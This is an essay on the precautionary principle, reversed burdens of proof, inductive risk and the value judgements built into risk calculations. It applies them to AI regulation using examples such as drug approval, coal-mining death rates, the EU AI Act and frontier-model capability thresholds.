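Weak versions, like Rio's, rule out unfinished science as a reason for doing nothing. Few people object to that, but a government can accept it and still do nothing on the grounds that the measures cost too much. Strong versions, like Wingspread's, are open to objection because they require action.

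### Danger on both sides

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. Suppose a regulator holds back a new heart drug until its maker has proved it safe. Some patients will die waiting, so the principle forbids the delay too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only one of the two risks, usually the more vivid one.

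Stephen Gardiner's reply, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), is to limit the cases in which the principle applies. Gardiner interprets it as a "maximin" rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone in New York who is offered a much better job in Chicago but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin says to stay put. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds a fourth. Maximin is reasonable only if:

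- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept;
- the dangers are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

The flight to Chicago fails the first condition, because there are good statistics on plane crashes. The heart drug fails the second, because patients care very much about the gain. The principle doesn't apply in either case, so it doesn't forbid the flight or the drug.

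Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead limits the remedy, which must be proportionate. For Steel, this means consistent and efficient. To check consistency, a regulator applies the same thresholds of harm and evidence to the remedy as to the original danger. If a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe is enough to condemn burning coal, it is also enough to condemn a remedy. A carbon tax would probably pass, but a plan to dim the sun with reflective particles might not. Efficiency means preferring the cheapest of the remedies that pass.

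Steel's test works only if the harm threshold is high enough for some remedy to stay below it. If a single possible death triggers the principle, almost every remedy fails the test and Sunstein's objection applies again. The two replies therefore answer the objection for carefully written principles, but not for the Wingspread version taken literally. They also make the thresholds more important, because a small change in what counts as catastrophic or realistic can decide whether the principle applies.

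### Who has to prove what

The reversed burden of proof is the part of the precautionary principle that looks most like blame. A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses, because the law presumes the defendant innocent. If a developer must show that its AI model is safe before releasing it, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer, and critics can fairly ask whether this amounts to a presumption of guilt.

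Those who object to making a developer prove that its model is safe have a case. The developer loses a freedom that others enjoy, although nobody has shown that it has done or will do harm. It may also have to prove a negative, since no finite series of tests can show that no user will ever find a dangerous use for a model. And if a legislature places this burden on one industry and not another, it may be expressing distrust of the people who run the first.

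Drug approval is the usual example of requiring evidence of safety before a product is sold. Until 1962, an American company could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period. Then the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded by requiring companies to wait for FDA approval and to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The rule only decides who bears the burden when a drug's effects are unknown, and nobody takes it to mean that a company with an untested drug is guilty of something. Before the change, patients bore more of that burden because they took drugs that no one had tested properly. Companies now bear more of it, along with patients who wait for good drugs. It makes practical sense for companies to produce the evidence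 because they have the drug and expect to profit from it.

A good excuse for missing evidence doesn't change the decision either. If a fire destroys a company's trial records through no fault of its own, the FDA still can't approve the drug, because it doesn't know whether the drug is safe. This differs from a presumption of guilt, under which a court would at least consider the fire as an excuse.

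The reply answers the objection about blame, but it doesn't show that reversing the burden of proof is always fair. A drug company knows roughly which trials it must run, and the FDA weighs benefits against side effects. If a law demanded proof of safety without saying what would count as proof, it could work as a permanent ban.

The presumption of innocence depends on a comparison of errors. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Criminal courts require strong evidence because they consider a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal. Someone who reverses the burden of proof for dangerous technology thinks that wrongly allowing its release is worse than wrongly restricting it.

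### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that science can't avoid comparing errors in this way, because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Dressel's *Inductive risk* sets out the rest of the argument: no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The first needs far better evidence because a mistake about it would be morally more serious.

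Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". They use the idea to argue against the value-free ideal, which says that scientists should keep ethical and political values out of the core of their work, such as weighing data and choosing models. Nobody in this debate objects to letting values influence what scientists choose to study.

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a new AI model gives amateurs real help in making a biological weapon. Earlier evidence puts the chance that it does at 10%. If the regulator allows a model that does help, the public can expect $10 billion of damage, after subtracting the model's benefits. If it blocks a model that doesn't, the public loses $500 million, mostly in medical research. Suppose also that blocking works, and that the regulator simply multiplies costs by probabilities, which is itself a disputed choice.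 With *p* as the probability that the model helps, it should block the model when

*p* × $10 billion > (1 − *p*) × $0.5 billion.

This holds whenever *p* is above 0.5 ÷ 10.5, or about 4.8%. A second regulator, who values the lost research at $5 billion, gets a threshold of 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%. Under Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, the threshold for a criminal conviction is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

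The laboratory makes a similar choice when it decides how many amateurs must succeed before it reports that the model is dangerous. A cautious rule that requires few successes would catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 30% of harmless ones. A strict rule that requires more successes would flag only 5% of harmless models but miss 40% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Misses a dangerous model | Flags a harmless model | Expected cost if a wrong block costs $500 million | Expected cost if it costs $5 billion |
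|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 30% | $185 million | $1.4 billion |
| Strict | 40% | 5% | $422.5 million | $625 million |

For the first figure, missed dangers cost $50 million (10% × 5% × $10 billion) and false alarms cost $135 million (90% × 30% × $500 million). The cautious rule is better for the first regulator and the strict rule is better for the second, although the two regulators agree on every probability.

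The strict rule accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, as many sciences do by convention. An experimenter might adopt that figure out of habit, without thinking about weapons, and would miss two in every five dangerous models. Elliott argues that such a choice is value-laden even if nobody considers its consequences, because it affects the public and the evidence doesn't determine it.

### Reporting probabilities instead

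In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, denied Rudner's first step, that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. A scientist can't know all the uses of a result, and different uses require different standards. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children.

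In the weapons test, the laboratory would publish the probability that the model is dangerous instead of declaring it dangerous or safe. If the model fails under the cautious rule, that probability rises from 10% to about 26%. The laboratory could report this figure without taking sides, and the first regulator would then block the model while the second would allow it.

Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from inductive risk in 2000, answers that scientists make value-laden choices long before they reach the probability. Her best-known case is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who later re-examined the study's liver slides counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as a tumour is more likely to overestimate the danger, and one who counts none is more likely to underestimate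 it. The weapons laboratory has to make the same kind of choice about how to classify an amateur who nearly succeeds. Douglas adds that the probability is itself uncertain, so a scientist has to decide when it is good enough to report.

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray defends value-neutral risk assessment against these arguments, but only for the weighing and interpretation of evidence, which MacGillivray says should aim only at the truth. MacGillivray thinks it would be "ludicrous" to claim that risk analysis as a whole is free of values, since people have to choose which risks to study and how to judge consequences.

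On this view, Rudner's followers misunderstand what risk assessors do. Assessors mostly estimate quantities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Uncertainty about a probability isn't much of a problem for them, because they can fold it into the probability. If the 10% in the weapons test was uncertain, and 5% and 15% were equally likely to be right, the laboratory could still use 10%. It could also say how far it expects new data to move the figure, much as the UN's climate panel attaches levels of confidence to its findings. For near misses, it could run the analysis both ways and report both results. MacGillivray would then have decision-makers state their values openly and apply them to those results.

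There is also a democratic argument for this division of labour, because pathologists are not elected. If a laboratory's staff quietly inflate their estimate because they fear weapons more than they value medical research, they have made a decision that belongs to the regulator.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that these methods reduce the problem without removing it. The claim that the probability is 26% could itself be wrong. The laboratory can analyse near misses in two ways or ten, but it must stop somewhere and decide which analyses to report. It also has to balance being informative against avoiding error, and no formal method determines where to strike that balance. An estimate of "somewhere between 1% and 60%", for example, is very likely to be true but of little use to anyone.

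Hicks and colleagues accept that scientists shouldn't impose their private values, but think they can use public ones, such as a regulator's legal duty to protect health. Elliott notes that American and European procedures for industrial chemicals already typically err towards overestimating risk, because public health is a social priority. One tool is a safety factor, which divides the dose that seems safe in animals by 10, 100 or 1,000 to allow for differences between animals and people. In reply to the whole argument, MacGillivray says that official rules like these leave individual analysts little discretion, but concedes that this only moves the value judgement to whoever writes the rules.

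MacGillivray is right that assessors should report probabilities where they can. When data are plentiful, the role left for value judgements may be too small to matter. Tests of new AI models rarely have that much data, so Hicks and colleagues are probably closer to the truth there. Dressel reaches a middle position by imagining a perfect scientist, who isn't forced to use ethical values but sometimes ought to.

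Dressel also takes seriously the fear that values will lead to wishful thinking. Values may affect how much evidence someone demands, but they aren't evidence. The regulator who prizes medical research is entitled to a threshold of 33%, but wanting the model to be harmless doesn't entitle her to read the laboratory's figure of 26% as 10%.

This dispute does not depend on whether the AI developer behaved well, though the assessor can be to blame. Hicks and colleagues note that Douglas limits scientists' responsibility to the foreseeable consequences of their errors, and ties that responsibility to the legal ideas of recklessness and negligence. A laboratory that did not consider what would happen if it missed a dangerous model could be at fault. That would be a reason to distrust its report, but it would not change how dangerous the model is.

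### Precaution in current AI proposals

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence demand for a ban on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers would build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the project. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

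The proposed ban applies a strong precautionary principle with a reversed burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists grave harms, from lost jobs and civil liberties to possible human extinction. Disagreement among scientists is enough to keep the ban in place. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count, how many dissenters a broad consensus can have, and how safe "safely" is. The second condition for lifting the ban, public support, isn't about risk, since the public could refuse a technology that every scientist considered safe.

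The institute also complains that companies are pursuing the technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent, which is at least close to blame. But the ban would apply equally to a company with excellent guardrails.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would continue developing AI unless persuaded that it isn't safe, rather than stop until experts agree that it is, as the signatories would. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits would be lost. Amodei also believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

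The argument about authoritarian states is Sunstein's objection in a new setting. It also raises the problem of consistency in Steel's sense. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to justify banning superintelligence, the same standard might rule out a ban in one country, because that ban could hand the lead to a dictatorship. A worldwide ban would avoid that danger. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues along these lines in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Whether a ban passes the consistency test therefore depends on a forecast about China as well as on values.

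Amodei's alternative to a ban is a law with several milder measures. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The government could block the training or release of any model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on technology and investing, compares this power to a licence to train, because an agency could use it even when no harm was imminent.

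The word "unacceptable" requires a value judgement, as any risk-based rule does. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. Officials will still have to make those calls under a defined process, but the process can make them public and open to appeal.

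Amodei's account of where the risk comes from makes it harder to separate judgements of risk from judgements of blame. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". A regulator judging the model's risk would therefore have to look into the developer's conduct, much as a court does in a negligence case. But the regulator would be looking for signs of danger rather than fault, since a good excuse for skipping the final checks would not make the model any safer.

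Under Amodei's proposal, whether a company may release a model would depend on how dangerous the model is, but fault would still determine who pays for any harm afterwards. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should continue to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault", and that obeying the new law should be no defence.

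Anthropic has already taken some precautions of its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. These steps need little evidence to justify them because they are a small burden compared with a ban, though Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when rivals are only a few months apart. They may also achieve little. Lifland reports modelling in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and considers this a slight underestimate.

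### Are the probabilities good enough to act on?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on any estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car crashes, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. Human extinction caused by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement, and a good record of forecasting ordinary events doesn't show that someone can forecast this one.

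The estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

The unreliability of the numbers is a serious problem at some thresholds and hardly matters at others. If a restriction would prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, and both estimates are high enough to justify restricting. If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and only one group's estimate is high enough. At 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%, and neither estimate is high enough.

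Gardiner's version of precaution applies only when reliable probabilities are missing, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint would help to satisfy his first condition. But his fourth condition requires the danger to be realistic, and critics who think AI extinction is science fiction will say it isn't. His second condition is doubtful too, because many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that advanced AI might bring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for cures to most major diseases within five to ten years.

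A government that leaves superintelligence unrestricted is also betting on how dangerous it is, so rejecting the probabilities doesn't make inaction neutral. The critics are more convincing when they say that drastic measures need better evidence than modest ones. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly complains that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. A ban lasting decades could cost thousands of times as much as a 14-day wait, so anyone who demands the ban needs either a much higher probability of disaster or good reason to think that the ban would do much more to prevent it.

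## Risk calculations: the choices behind a number

To say how risky an AI system is, somebody has to decide which harms to forecast, whose harms count, over what period, and compared with what, even if the forecasts are perfect. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. But Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines give a specific method for calculating it.

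Coal mining shows how much depends on these decisions, because the industry has more than a century of records.

### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Accidents killed 643 American coal miners in 1950 and 260 in 1970, according to the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's table *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. That table also gives the number of miners, and the government table *Coal Production, 1949-2007* gives the output, so the death rate can be calculated per miner or per unit of coal produced.

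| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Output (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million short tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

Coal mining became much safer per ton of coal but more dangerous per miner. Fischhoff's *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies written for the US National Research Council, attributes the difference to rising productivity. By 1970 each miner produced more than three and a half times as much coal as before, so producing a given amount put far fewer people in danger. Fischhoff takes the example from the risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson, who thought that deaths per ton would matter more to a country that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per worker to a union leader.

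The choice of years also affects the result. The death rate per miner rose by 26% between 1949 and 1969 but fell by 28% between 1951 and 1971, because 1951 was an unusually bad year. Three-year averages around 1950 and 1970 show a rise of only 7%, which fits Crouch and Wilson's description of the work as marginally riskier. Deaths per ton fell sharply in all of these comparisons.

The death rate also depends on decisions about who and what to count. Since 1973 MSHA has included office workers among the miners, which lowers the rate without making anyone underground safer. The figures leave out miners who died of black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. Someone interested only in risk to the public might leave out nearly all mining deaths, since the victims worked in the industry.

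Fischhoff lists other units that analysts have used, including deaths per hour of exposure, lost working days and lost life expectancy. Suppose one machine kills a 20-year-old who would have lived another 60 years, and another kills four 75-year-olds who would each have lived another 12. The second machine is four times as bad if we count deaths, but the first is worse if we count lost years, by 60 to 48. Reports from the US National Academies add that a single summary figure may not satisfy people who believe that some groups deserve special protection, or that some injuries are especially bad.

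These are all value judgements, but none of them involves blame. A union leader who prefers to measure deaths per miner is showing concern for miners, but she need not think the mine owners did anything wrong.

### Two systems with ten expected deaths

Suppose AI system A causes ten accidents a year, each killing one person. System B normally harms nobody, but each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. Their risk scores depend on how a regulator combines probability with severity.

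| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply probability by deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Square the deaths in each event, then multiply by its probability | 10 | 10 million |
| Multiply, but ignore events with a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0 |

Multiplying gives the average number of deaths per year over a very long time. As Fischhoff notes, anyone who relies on averages treats a steady toll the same as a rare catastrophe. But the two systems would be very different to live with, because system A kills people every year, while system B would probably do nothing for thousands of years and might then destroy a city.

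Squaring the number of deaths reflects the view that losing many people at once is worse than losing the same number separately, for example because no community would be left to recover. Squaring makes system B a million times worse than system A. It also implies that one accident killing 1,000 people is as bad as a million separate deaths, which few people would accept. A milder version raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, which gives system B a score of about 158, 16 times system A's. Choosing between these powers is a value judgement, so no experiment could show which is right.

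There are also reasons to ignore very small probabilities. Estimates of rare events are often little better than guesses, and a regulator that tried to address every remote possibility would have no time for accidents that happen every week. But a calculation that ignores very small probabilities gives system B, which could kill a million people, the same score as a system that could never hurt anyone.

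Gasiola and colleagues describe another option, which they call "severity-first". A regulator starts with how bad the harm could be, and estimates probabilities only for systems whose possible harms pass some level of severity. If that level were 1,000 deaths in one event, system B would get a full assessment and system A would get none. A "probability-first" regulator with a cut-off at 1 in 10,000 would do the opposite.

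They argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach, since it bans some uses of AI without asking how likely the harm is. They combine this with a "balancing analysis", which also considers the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. This may describe well how the EU decides what to restrict, but it is a strange reading of "risk". If benefits count as lowering a system's risk, people may call a system safe when they mean it is dangerous but worth having. It is clearer to estimate the danger separately and then decide whether the benefits justify it.

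### The probability of what?

Whether a risk falls below the 1 in 10,000 cut-off also depends on how the regulator defines an event. System B has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing its catastrophe over a century, so a regulator that calculated risk per century could not ignore it. If people have a billion conversations a year with system A, and ten of those lead to a death, the chance per conversation is 1 in 100 million, so a regulator that calculated risk per conversation could ignore system A.

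Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point using weather forecasts. A 40% chance of rain could mean rain on 40% of days like this one, for about 40% of the day, or over about 40% of the area. Likewise, "probability" in the AI Act could refer to a single interaction or to everything a system does in a year. The difference matters most for small harms that add up. One social media post may barely affect anyone's mental health, but millions of people see such posts every day.

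Some of the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can count them. A statistician who relies only on observed frequencies would put the probability of an AI-designed bioweapon at zero, while a Bayesian statistician would start with a prior estimate above zero and revise it as evidence comes in. Either could then choose the middle of the plausible range, the top for caution, or the bottom to avoid needless regulation.

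This ambiguity allows companies to choose whichever interpretation suits them, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". For example, a company could rely on observed frequencies and collect as little data as possible. If it records no harm, it can report a probability of zero, and therefore a risk of zero. The AI Act gives companies a reason to try this, because it leaves part of the classification to them and a lower risk class means fewer duties. Regulators who want more control are tempted to choose interpretations that make the risk higher.

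Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. This would make it harder to rely on one convenient definition, but someone would still have to choose which definitions to include.

A company that picks a definition to mislead its regulator deserves blame. But the regulator can redo the calculation without finding out whether the company meant to mislead, because the corrected figure would be the same if the company's statistician had made an honest mistake.

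### How bad is a harm?

The AI Act covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, as well as deaths. Harm to rights is harder to count. When someone's personal data leak, the harm may be a fear of future misuse or a loss of control over their own life, with no visible injury.

Courts sometimes assign a monetary value to such harms. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU. Damage to democracy is much harder to value in money. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking harms by severity, perhaps on a coarse scale from low to very high.

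A ranking avoids the problem of prices but is difficult to combine with probabilities. Suppose a regulator ranks a serious privacy breach at 2 and a death at 4. If it multiplies these ranks by probabilities, a certain breach scores the same as a 50% chance of death. Hardly anyone would agree that the two are equally bad, and the ranking doesn't justify treating them as equal, because it shows only that death is worse, not how much worse.

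The 2018 paper *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* argues that the standard concept of risk already mixes facts with values, and identifies scales of severity as one of the main difficulties. It also treats disputes about what a risk assessment should cover as partly disputes about values.

Judgements of severity can also involve blame. Gasiola and colleagues mention "culpability" among the dimensions that researchers have proposed for rating severity. Suppose two companies leak the same medical records to the same criminals, one by selling them and the other because a trusted employee stole them. If culpability counts towards severity, the company that sold the records is rated as causing the more severe harm because it is more to blame, although the patients are equally exposed.

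Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, would also let intent count when describing a risk. They compare risk to the concept of a game. Games may have opponents, time limits or winners, but no such feature is essential. Similarly, they think people can describe a risk by some mixture of probability, fairness, voluntariness, "intentionality" and other attributes, none of which is essential.

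A regulator can still treat intent as evidence of what someone will do next, as with the cook who refused to wash her hands. Intent then belongs in the estimate of probability. If the regulator also adds it to severity, a death counts as more severe only because someone is to blame for it.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Compared with having no such system, system A causes ten deaths a year, but if it replaces an older system that killed twelve people a year, it prevents two. If rival products already create a 0.9 in 100,000 yearly chance of the same catastrophe as system B, and adding system B raises the chance to 1 in 100,000, then system B adds one expected death a year instead of ten.

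Leaving out an alternative can have the same effect. The National Academies describe comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s that left out the option of slowing growth in energy demand. Each source can look more acceptable when it is compared only with the other.

AI companies use several baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which danger grows unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack on a hospital is 1%, and a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the current level. Ten models in a row could each add 0.1 points and pass, raising the chance to 2%.

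Suppose two companies sell equally good hacking models. Either model alone would raise the chance of an attack on a hospital from 1% to 2%, and having both would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk as long as the other is on sale, but withdrawing both would halve the chance of an attack.

The best baseline depends on the decision. To judge whether withdrawing one model would protect anybody, a regulator has to consider what attackers would use instead. Measuring how dangerous AI has become requires a fixed baseline.

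The result also depends on the size of the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much damage a model would add through hacking. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, and takes the difference. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million, so the damage is $100 million. If a model increases the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 6%, the damage rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million.

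They then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. A model that anyone can download may do more damage than one that stays on the company's servers, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

As a baseline without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A model that increased damage by 1% would therefore add $5 billion by the first measure and $166 million by the second. The choice of measure determines whether the increase exceeds the $1 billion in damage that California's law on advanced AI includes in its definition of a catastrophic risk. However, Anterola and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly comparable, since the law covers property damage from a single incident and their estimate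 includes a whole year's spending on defence.

They also say their other inputs are their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Their method is most useful for showing which assumptions the companies have left unstated.

Choosing a baseline resembles assigning blame when the baseline describes how a company should have behaved. Suppose a hacking model raises the chance of an attack on a hospital from 1% to 2%, but would have raised it only to 1.4% if the developer had added the usual safeguards. A regulator that counts only the extra 0.6 percentage points is measuring how far the developer fell short, much as a court does in a negligence case, even though the hospital faces the full increase of 1 percentage point.

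Comparisons with competitors can also bring blame into a risk estimate by excusing a company. The fact that others sell similar models is relevant if withdrawing this one would make no difference to the danger. But a regulator that lowers its estimate because singling out one company seems unfair is judging what the company deserves.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Older industries often state risk limits as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

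People had to choose these limits, because engineers could not have discovered them by studying reactors or planes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote its guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk, HSE (1988), after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that it do so. Setting those guidelines meant deciding how much danger to accept in return for electricity.

Whether system A would meet the nuclear limits depends on who bears the risk. If its ten deaths a year could occur among anyone in a country of 100 million people, each person's risk is 1 in 10 million, which is broadly acceptable. If the same ten deaths all occur among 50,000 people who live near the machines it controls, each person's risk is 1 in 5,000, which is unacceptable.

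The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes this concern for individuals a basic principle in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which requires that "no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm". A regulator worried about catastrophes needs a separate limit for them, because a limit on individual risk would not stop system B. Each person in the same country would face only a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in its catastrophe.

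Other ONR guidance contains an official rule for combining probability with severity. For people outside a nuclear site, the highest target dose of radiation is 1 millisievert for faults with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000, 10 for faults between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 100 for rarer ones. A fault that is ten times rarer can therefore deliver ten times the dose, roughly as if ONR were multiplying probability by dose. For people on the site, the targets are higher, at 20, 200 and 500 millisieverts, but the last step increases the dose only two and a half times.

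Companies that build frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or restrictions. Some companies, including xAI and Magic, have defined these thresholds by scores on benchmark tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Anterola and colleagues compare what three companies had published by early 2026 about thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's "High" level applied to a model that removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Google DeepMind's threshold applied when a model gave attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, which depended on the harm that would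 probably follow rather than on what the model could do.

An ability is closer to a hazard than to a risk, because it stays the same wherever the model runs and whoever uses it. Ziosi and colleagues complain that capability thresholds often neglect these circumstances, and that this makes it hard to say how strong the safeguards should be. They also find that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests.

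ONR's draft principles suggest a partial defence of capability thresholds, because they allow inspectors to concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when the size of the risk is uncertain. Since nobody has good risk estimates for most AI catastrophes, it makes sense to monitor what models can do. But the nuclear industry also limits risk itself, and AI companies that rely only on capability thresholds have not said how much risk to the public they consider acceptable.

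Neither a numerical limit nor a test score involves blame. The British requirement to reduce nuclear risks as far as is "reasonably practicable" comes closer to blame, because it depends on what an operator could have done. If two plants are equally dangerous but only one operator could have made its plant safer cheaply, only that plant fails the requirement. This is similar to Learned Hand's test for negligence, except that a personal excuse would not help.

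### A budget for risk

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose giving an AI system a numerical risk budget and checking continually whether it stays within it. They define risk as expected harm, added up over every possible outcome. They divide the total among the system's data, hardware and models, and require that

data risk + hardware risk + model risk ≤ total budget.

Suppose the budget is ten expected deaths a year, with three for data, two for hardware and five for models. If the estimates are four, one and four, the total is nine, so the system passes even though the estimate for data exceeds its share. CENTRY would update these estimates as it observed how the system behaved. When the risk grew too high, it would change the system's data, hardware or models.

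Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain assumptions, a system would stay within its budget. But they say somebody else must supply the two most disputed parts, the measure of harm and the acceptable budget. Systems A and B would both just meet a budget of ten expected deaths. If the measure of harm squared the number of deaths in each event, system B's expected harm would be a million times the same budget.

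Monitoring would probably also work much better for system A, because ten deaths a year would soon show up in the data, while system B might show no faults before the catastrophe.

### What a calculation can get right

Kunreuther and Slovic conclude from choices like these that there is no "objective risk", although they accept that the dangers are real. This goes too far, because a statement about risk can be right or wrong once someone has chosen a unit, a period and a population. American coal mining had fewer deaths per ton in 1970 than in 1950, but more deaths per miner. A mine owner and a union leader may disagree about which change matters more, but either would be mistaken to deny that both happened.

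Some conclusions hold under every reasonable definition. Between 1950 and 2007, yearly deaths in American coal mines fell from 643 to 34, deaths per million tons from 1.15 to 0.03, and deaths per 1,000 miners from 1.33 to 0.28. Counting office workers as miners would lower the last rate, but they would have to make up almost four-fifths of the workforce to explain the whole drop. Someone who denies that the work became safer can't defend that denial as a difference in values.

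A definition of risk can also be better or worse for a given purpose. If a health ministry wants to know how many people system A will kill next year, it needs the number of conversations as well as the chance of death per conversation. An analyst who reported only the chance per conversation would not answer the ministry's question, even if the figure were correct.

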